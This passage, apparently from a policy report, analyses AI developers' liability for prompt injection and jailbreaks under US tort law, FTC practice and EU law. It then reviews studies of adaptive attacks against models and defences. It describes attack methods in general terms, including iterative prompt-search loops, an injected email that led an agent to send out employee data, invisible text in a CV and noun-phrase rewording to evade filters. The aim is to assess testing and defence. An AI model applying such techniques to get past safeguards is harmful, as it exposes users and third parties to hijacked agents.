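Breaking with industry custom hurts a company in court more than following it helps. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. They also treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. A court would probably treat a fixed test the same way, so failing would count heavily against the developer and passing would help only a little. Timm and colleagues reached a similar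 view of their own test on technical grounds.

Jailbreaks also complicate liability because a criminal, not the developer, does the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that defendants are usually not liable for someone else's misuse if they could not have foreseen it. AI companies would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, because they have warned about it publicly for years. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and American tort law differs from state to state. A developer might therefore be liable for a jailbreak in one state but not for the same jailbreak in another.

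### "Reasonable security" before the Federal Trade Commission

American regulators have applied a reasonableness standard to computer security for more than twenty years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, and it has used this power against companies with poor data security. The legal test for unfairness is close to Hand's formula. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

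In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the systems of the hotel group Wyndham three times and stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of customers, which led to more than $10 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it should have. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed. A federal appeals court rejected this objection in 2015, reasoning that the statute already required Wyndham to weigh costs against benefits and that after two break-ins the company should have known that its security fell short.

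LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had more success. File-sharing software that an employee installed on a work computer had exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but held that courts could not enforce a command to be reasonable. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert to say whether a particular measure was necessary, and the order would give the judge no way to choose between them.

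The two decisions are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. In *Wyndham*, the court considered whether past conduct could be judged by a general standard, and there was a list of specific failures to judge. The order in *LabMD* governed a company's future conduct. For AI, a court can reasonably find after a successful attack that a developer was careless, but a regulator that wants the developer to fix its model has to specify what to fix. The FTC has since written more specific orders.

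Even *Wyndham* ended in a settlement that relied on a fixed standard. The FTC agreed to treat annual certification under the payment card industry's security rules as meeting its requirement for a security programme covering card data.

### The European approach

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

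The safety people are entitled to expect from a product depends on circumstances such as its foreseeable use, how its maker presents it, and the cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. The test is what the public at large may expect, so a maker cannot make an unsafe product safe just by adding a warning. A product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later, so a model would not become defective merely because a competitor's new release resists more attacks.

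The directive also has a state-of-the-art defence, under which the maker is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a small company cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research. The defence must hold for the whole time the product is under the maker's control. For a model on the developer's own servers, that lasts until the day of the harm.

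The developer of the model that passed in March would therefore lose the defence once the September jailbreak became known. Before that, the outcome depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is weakness to this method, perhaps nobody could have discovered it in March. If it is weakness to jailbreaks in general, everyone knew about it, and the developer has to argue instead that nobody was entitled to expect more resistance. The directive does not settle which description is right.

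The directive also covers only some losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If a hijacked agent empties its user's bank account, the user probably has no claim under the directive, since the loss is purely financial.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone suffers harm. Its robustness requirements are in Article 15, which applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

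In the EU AI Act, "robustness" mostly means resistance to errors and faults, and deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. Article 15 sets no pass mark. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare an attack success rate. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It requires measures against inputs designed to make a model fail only "where appropriate".

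Article 15 would clearly cover the case of the recruiter whose model approved a CV because of a line of invisible text, since recruitment is a high-risk use and the candidate had no authority to change the outcome. But the article does not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 so that the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A CV-scoring system put on the market before the requirements apply will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

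Legislators postponed the requirements so that the necessary standards would be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The delay is a point in favor of fixed tests, because the EU had required appropriate security and then concluded that companies needed more detail before they could comply. Once the standards exist, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the requirements.

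### What to expect of a developer when nobody has a complete fix

The developers and security agencies that work most closely on prompt injection do not expect it to go away. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. David C also doubts that a complete fix will come. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into using its powers for them. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, said on 2 December 2026 that no vendor "can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

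Companies that sell agents benefit when customers expect less of them, but David C works for a government agency with nothing to sell. His reason is also more specific than OpenAI's comparison with scams. He blames the way current models mix instructions with data, so a different design could do better, as a reader commented on Schneier's post. A law that assumed prompt injection could never be fixed could therefore go out of date, just as a fixed test can.

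Nobody could lawfully offer an agent that reads email if every successful injection broke the law, but excusing every failure because no complete fix exists would give developers no reason to try. Hand's formula supports a standard between these extremes, because a developer that cannot reduce the probability of an attack to zero can still reduce the loss.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates this with a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the size of refunds. If an injected instruction succeeds 2% of the time against an agent that can pay out up to $10,000, the expected loss is $200 per attack. Halving the success rate would cut the loss to $100, but requiring a person's approval for any refund above $100 would cut it to $2, assuming the person notices the fraud.

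Such limits matter because the most effective attacks now look like ordinary content. OpenAI describes a 2025 email that posed as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and instructed the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user made one particular request. A filter would have had to recognise that the email was deceptive, often without the information needed to tell. OpenAI therefore added a check that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user first or blocks the transfer.

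Governments have started to give similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, so a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods and standards mature, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A court could use that advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done in 2026.

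Developers should still try to prevent attacks even when they have limited the damage attacks can do. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI trained a model to attack the browser's agent. The attacker proposes a prompt injection, tries it in a simulation, and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it several times. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and sent the improved version to all Atlas users. Few outsiders could match this attacker, because it has access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from them.

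Under a reasonable-care standard, a record like that would be good evidence for OpenAI, but it could also count against the company, because a developer can't call an attack unforeseeable once it has found it. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover them. A court can also consider what a developer should have known, but that helps only if someone else can show what a proper search would have found.

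### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to judging afterwards is that an attack looks obvious once it has worked. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and told others that the city had gone without it and a flood had followed. Most of those judging in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent. Telling people to ignore the outcome did not eliminate this hindsight bias.

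Dated evidence can reduce the problem. A court can check when researchers first published a technique, and testers can run it against the version of the model on sale at the time and against its competitors. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation of safety work lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care. Such evidence moves attention from the outcome to what the developer built. It is available only if someone has kept the old model and the records, and a developer expecting a lawsuit might prefer not to keep them.

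Vagueness is a real problem, as *LabMD* showed, but a vague standard can still be clear in obvious cases. Wyndham did not need a list of required safeguards to know that it should not store card numbers in readable text on a system that hackers had already entered twice. A developer whose model falls to a jailbreak that its competitors blocked months earlier is in much the same position. The objection is stronger for a developer near the frontier, which may not know whether the standard requires one more layer of defence. Some vagueness is also useful, because a company cannot tune its model to an unwritten test.

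Critics also doubt that judges and juries can assess AI security. Fathom, a group that favours standards written and updated by experts, gives the example of a juror deciding whether an AI company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. It expects AI to have changed so much by then that other companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply that regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, and that lobbyists find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. They accept that courts are slow, however. Cases can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent.

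The standard can help small firms because it adjusts to the size of the risk. If an AI homework tutor has a 5% chance each year of causing $200,000 of harm, its expected annual loss is $10,000, and no court applying Hand's formula would demand a $2 million monitor. But the cost of proving that a firm acted reasonably does not shrink in the same way. LabMD won its case against the FTC in 2018, although it had stopped operating in 2014, which it blamed on the FTC's investigation.

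The threat of damages also deters poorly when losses could exceed what a company is worth. A company worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. The lawyers who make the best case for reasonable care do not want to rely on it alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, partly because of this problem. Ramakrishnan, who defends the negligence standard at length, also calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

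### Disagreements about facts

Much of the remaining disagreement between the two camps is empirical. The case for fixed tests depends on whether passing one predicts resistance to attackers who adapt. If it does, a cheap test provides most of the benefit expected of a moving standard, and there is little reason to pay for expert witnesses. But if attackers can break models that pass as easily as models that fail, a buyer who relies on a pass is worse off than one who knows the model is untested.

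The two camps also disagree about how long tests stay informative. A test that stays informative for five years can be written into a statute, but if developers learn to pass it within six months, or attackers switch to other methods, a general duty of care starts to look more practical.

Both sides also cite the history of security certification, which governments and industries have used for decades on products from payment systems to smart cards. Supporters credit it with removing the worst products from the market, while critics believe it mainly taught companies to satisfy auditors. Breaches among certified companies and products can help show who is right.

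## Does passing a fixed test predict resistance to an attacker who adapts?

A low attack success rate on a fixed test is poor evidence of how often an adaptive attacker will succeed. Adaptive attackers have broken most of the published defences that stopped nearly every static attack, and they do much better than static attacks against commercial models. Fixed-test scores may still rank systems roughly correctly, which could be enough for a minimum standard.

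### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked fall into four types.

| Type | How it works | Defences | Result of the strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that marks untrusted text, repeats the user's task or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% against each |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96% to 100% |
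| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to block suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Success of 71% against PIGuard and about 90% or more against the others |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task with Data Sentinel; 95% success against MELON |

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by how the system responds, keeps the best and revises them. One family of attacks uses the model's internal calculations (its gradients) to work out which changes of wording would help. A second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In a third, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth, people carry out the loop themselves.

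The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence. This matters because knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a great deal. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked this knowledge and 95% when the attacker had it.

For the human attacks, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. Contestants beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%, so a tester who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of them.

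Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the adaptive search more than 95% of the time, but the gap depended on the model. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time, which already exposed the weakness, and adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time. With GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 0% and 47%.

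The full results, which cover 32 combinations of a model with a defence or with none, allow a rough check of whether static scores predicted resistance to the adaptive search. In 12 combinations, the static attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 89% of tasks, or 69% on average. In the other 20, the adaptive search succeeded in 93% of tasks on average. Perfect static scores were associated with better resistance, but eight of the 12 belong to GPT-5 Mini, which was harder to attack even without a defence.

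Small differences between static success rates above zero were less informative. Adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 89% where static attacks succeeded 1% to 6% of the time, and 95% where static attacks succeeded at least 15% of the time. A regulator who set the limit at 10% would have passed the first group and failed the second, although attackers could break both. However, the static test used a single attack template, and a more varied test might have predicted better.

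Most of the 12 defences were academic prototypes. The team left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would have failed automatically in most of the chosen tasks. The results therefore apply to defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, as most chatbot safeguards do.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers had seen the same pattern in image recognition. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mistakes a cat for a lorry. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against such pictures. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the calculation that attackers used to find the alteration. They adapted the calculation and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

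Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences. By then, most designers had tried to test their defences adaptively, but they had missed attacks that outsiders found. A regulator should therefore be cautious about accepting a developer's own adaptive test.

Image researchers eventually developed automated attacks reliable enough to use as a common test, but language models have no equivalent yet. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and less reliable than those on image classifiers, and skilled people still find attacks that the programs miss.

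### Measurements on newer systems

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported a similar gap in AgentDojo tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that red-teamers developed for the tests succeeded 81% of the time.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences on AgentDojo against five static attacks and six adaptive ones. For each defence, they counted only the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points rather than 20.1.

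Even these gaps may overstate how much adapting helps an attacker. The team ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which it had selected as vulnerable. Without any defence, the highest success rate on Qwen3-4B also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so more than half of the 20-point gap appears even when there is no defence to adapt to. Some of that rise may come from better attacks on the model itself and some from the choice of cases.

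**More tries or better tries?**

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a static one, so the extra attempts alone could explain a higher success rate. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of adapting from the effect of extra attempts in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They had three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see the target's earlier replies and had up to 15 rounds, while the target received each attempt in a fresh conversation.

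In the first round, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time, respectively. This increase doesn't by itself show that adaptation helped. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, close to the measured rate.

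The team ran a control experiment on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but could not see this history won none of 36. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the attackers must have been learning from the replies. The sample is small, though, and the targets only wrote answers and did not operate real tools.

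**Commercial models**

The largest comparison on commercial models is about jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) updated an earlier red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and graded the answers more strictly. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

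Six static templates, which disguised requests with codes or role-play for example, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded for 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. The static figures count each request six times, so the static attacks could have worked for at most 1.0% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5, if every success was on a different request. The adaptive search's success rate per request was therefore at least eight times as high for Opus 4.8 and more than twenty times as high for Fable 5.

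The adaptive search still failed on more than nine requests in ten, a very different result from those against academic defences. How worrying a 5% rate is depends on the harm. An attacker will usually fail to get one particular answer, but will probably get several if any of a hundred harmful answers would do.

The best evidence on prompt injection against commercial models comes from a public contest that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5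 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, so they can't be compared directly with the higher figure of 90% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked. Successes in the contest also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

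### Why a clean random sample does not limit an attacker who chooses

A clean run of 300 random attempts limits only the average success rate of attacks drawn in the same way. If q(a) is the probability that the tester draws attack a, and s(a) is the probability that this attack works, the average is

Σ q(a) × s(a)

An attacker looks for the attack with the highest s(a) rather than drawing attacks at random. The average s(a) can be close to zero even when the highest is close to one.

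Suppose there are a million possible prompts, of which 1,000 always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a tester who tries 300 prompts at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who also chose at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works. But if each refusal let the attacker rule out half of the remaining prompts, ten refusals would reduce the million to about 1,000, which could be the ones that work. Real refusals are much less informative than that, but the control experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that models learn something from them.

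A successful attack can also be reused. Jain and colleagues resent 62 successful series of prompts, unchanged, to the model each had worked on and to the other two. They worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on the others in only 12%. An attacker who has succeeded once against a model therefore has a chance of succeeding again that is much closer to 67% than to the tester's measured average.

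The low figure for other models points to a general problem with static tests, which usually consist of attacks that worked on earlier or different models. These attacks may fail on a new model because it is robust, or only because they weren't developed against it. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on all of the closed models, but contestants broke every one of those models with other attacks.

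Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, that would put the success rate there below about 1.5%. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

A tester can get a more useful limit by sampling attackers instead of attacks. If 30 independent teams each spend a week on a system and all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such teams would succeed in a week. This takes far more work than sending 300 prompts, and the result applies only to teams with similar skill and resources.

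### How much the adaptive results prove

Most criminals have less computing power and information than the attackers in these studies. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks ample computing power and let those aimed at filters use the classifier's score for each attempt. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers could read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers accept that real attackers usually know less, and they treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

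But the attacks did not need enormous resources. In tasks where the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Anyone can send a hundred queries to a public chatbot. Someone who wants to hijack a commercial email agent can buy a subscription, practise on their own inbox and then send the finished attack to strangers. An agent that a bank has built for its own staff is much harder to practise on, so adaptive results probably overstate the danger there.

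Developers can also make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 31% of contests when the target had access to earlier rounds, compared with 57% when it did not. An attacker can get around this defense by starting a new conversation, unless the operator monitors the whole account.

Static tests are most useful for predicting resistance to people who copy published jailbreaks without changing them. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters against copied jailbreaks, even though they broke all four filters they tested. A school that buys a homework tutor may care more about whether pupils can jailbreak it with a prompt from social media than about what a skilled researcher could do in a week.

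**Repeating an adaptive test**

The result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the attacker. The six adaptive attacks that He and colleagues used against PIGuard on Qwen3-4B had success rates from 22.5% to 50%. Jain and colleagues' three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one found alone, though in three times as many contests. Two competent laboratories could easily reach different verdicts on the same product if the pass mark fell between their results.

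Human attackers vary even more. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter than without it for five of six models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers that much. More probably, different people attacked the two versions, or the same people put in different amounts of effort.

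Test results from different dates are difficult to compare because the attacker changes as well. Franco added a newer model, Fable 5.1, some months after the first two and tested it with a different, stronger attacking model. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, but the stronger attacker may explain part of the difference. A regulator could keep an old attacking model for comparison, but it would gradually become less representative of real attackers.

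**When the attacker finds nothing**

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore injected instructions, which reduced the success rate of static attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from its successes. In most cases it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from.

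The researchers wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks, although a company could have advertised the result as a 0% adaptive attack success rate. Their caution was sensible, because PISmith had at least some success against every defence when He and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B.

Testers can make a failed search more informative by first running the same attack on a system with a known weakness. If the attacker finds that weakness within its budget but finds nothing in the new product, the failed search is some evidence that the product is robust. If the attacker misses the known weakness too, the tester learns nothing about the product.

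### Do static scores rank systems correctly?

A buyer choosing between two products may not need to know the exact success rate of an adaptive attack, as long as the product with the better static score is also harder to break. FAR.AI's random and expert-built jailbreaks separated the same two weak models from the same two strong ones, but both sets were static. Comparisons between static and adaptive attacks have had mixed results. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest changes in ranking in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*. They used automated tools to revise a model's standing instructions to make its answers as dangerous as possible, as rated from 0 to 1 by another model.

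| Systems, in order | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 (Franco) | 0.04%, 0.17% | 5.0%, 8.5% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | 0.0%, 0.0%, 1.0% | 7.9%, 9.5%, 16.8% | Yes, but the first round did not separate Opus from GPT-5.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Shamsi and colleagues) | 0.05, 0.09, 0.22, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.79, 0.62, 0.77 | No, Qwen fell from second to last |
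| Qwen3-4B with PIGuard, Qwen3-4B without a defence (He and colleagues) | 3.3%, 33.3% | 33.8%, 32.1% | No, PIGuard's advantage disappeared |

Even when static and adaptive tests rank models in the same order, static scores can badly distort the size of the difference. Franco also used an attack that rewrites each request once in persuasive terms, without using the model's replies. It succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 3.00% against Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 looked about seven times as resistant. Under the adaptive search, it was only 1.7 times as resistant.

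He and colleagues' results allow a broader check because they cover nine versions of the same model: one without a defence, seven with existing defences and one with the team's own. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). On Qwen3-4B, the rank correlation between the average static and adaptive success rates is about 0.47, or about 0.91 if PIGuard is excluded. On Llama 3.1 8B, it is only about 0.28, or 0.64 without PIGuard.

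PIGuard probably did so well on the static test because it is a classifier trained to recognise known kinds of injection. He et al. show that an attacker can get past such a filter by rewriting a command as a noun phrase, so that "forward the report" becomes a remark about the need for a forwarding of the report. The adaptive attackers stopped using the wording that the filter recognised.

This suggests that a static test ranks systems best when their developers have not prepared for that kind of test. A legal pass mark would give every developer a reason to prepare by training on similar attacks. The favourable comparisons in the table come from models that did not need to pass those tests to stay on the market.

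Different adaptive tests can also rank the same defense differently. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but in the Qwen3-4B tests, adaptive attacks had a higher average success rate against it than against any of the other eight versions. The base models and attacks differed, and with 40 cases, a single success changes the rate for one attack by 2.5 percentage points. Rankings also depend on the task. In an earlier version of their paper, Jain and colleagues measured how similarly the three models ranked across the 21 scenarios, and found an agreement of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Opus 4.6 was by far the weakest at keeping a password secret, while Gemini was by far the weakest at rejecting forged authority.

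### A study that could settle the question

Nobody has yet tested whether fixed-test scores predict resistance to adaptive attackers across a large number of commercial systems. A good study would take about 50 systems in the form that customers use and freeze each version. One group would run the fixed test. Several independent teams would then attack every system without knowing the scores, each with the same budget of time, money and queries. Both parts would use the same harmful tasks and grading, so that differences in these could not cause a gap between the two results.

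A rank correlation of 0.47 among nine systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so static scores could be useless or excellent predictors of resistance to an adaptive attacker. With 50 systems, the range for the same correlation would be roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Testing 50 is feasible, since MLCommons has already run a static test on 39 models and Gray Swan's public tracker lists 54.

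Several attacking teams are necessary because a static test cannot predict an adaptive result that is itself mostly noise. In a simple statistical model, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is

√(reliability of the static test × reliability of the adaptive test)

Reliability here means how closely repeated runs of the same test agree. If it is 0.9 for the fixed test and 0.6 for the adaptive one, the correlation between their results should not exceed about 0.73, even if both tests measure the same quality. Researchers who don't compare the observed correlation with this limit might blame the fixed test for disagreements among the attackers.

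For a regulator, the most useful result would be how often adaptive attackers succeed against systems that passed the test and against systems that failed it. If attackers succeeded on 10% of tasks against passing systems and 60% against failing ones, the test would be a good way to remove weak products, even though the passing systems were not secure. If the figures were 55% and 60%, a buyer would learn almost nothing from a pass. The study should also compare systems just above the pass mark with those just below it, because a few very weak products could make any pass mark look useful.

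Government institutes could start with data they already have. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full results of the contest to the UK and US institutes that helped organise it, and Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The institutes could run a fixed test on the same model versions that are still available and compare how the models rank on the test and in the contest. This would not replace a study with equal budgets, because contestants chose which models to attack and how hard to try, but it would take less work and help show whether such a study is worth running.

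## How long does a fixed test keep its meaning?

Recent tests of prompt injection have lost much of their value within months or a few years because new models block almost every attack in them.

### From release to near-perfect scores

When Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in June 2024, their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. In January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained two small open models to resist injections. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. These figures come from different systems and attacks, so they give only a rough trend.

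AgentDojo's tasks have lasted better than its attacks. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks against the models trained with PIPETTE. A regulator could therefore keep a test's tasks and replace only its attacks, which would cost less than building a new test.

OpenAI's own injection tests have kept their meaning for a much shorter time. In the table, "direct" attacks come from a user who tries to override the operator's instructions, and "indirect" attacks come from content the model reads. GPT-Red is OpenAI's automated attacker.

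| OpenAI's test | Earlier share blocked | Later share blocked | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections through connected services | 99.8% (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 100% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Dropped |
| Injections in function calls | No earlier figure | 91.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | Dropped |
| GPT-Red, direct | 99.95% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August) | 99.99% (GPT-6 Astra) | Saturated |
| GPT-Red, indirect | 96.23% (before Astra) | 99.79% (GPT-6 Astra) | In use |

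The scores for connected services come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and the score for function calls comes from the security company NeuralTrust. The August score for direct attacks comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which explains that OpenAI dropped the two older tests because recent models had saturated them. Only ten weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol still missed 9% of the attacks in function calls.

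When models block almost every attack, the share blocked makes large differences in failure rate look small. On indirect attacks, the rise from 96.23% to 99.79% cut failures by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The indirect test also still separates models within one family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, scored 99.99% on direct attacks but 97.13% on indirect ones. The 97.13% figure is the blog CellCog's reading of OpenAI's system card. Cross dates the results to 7 October, but OpenAI added them to the card on 22 September.

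Astra did worse on attacks from outside the company. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers with 15 attempts had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the benchmark in Schneier's post, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, also with 15 attempts. A contract that sets a pass mark would have to name the version of the benchmark as well as its publisher.

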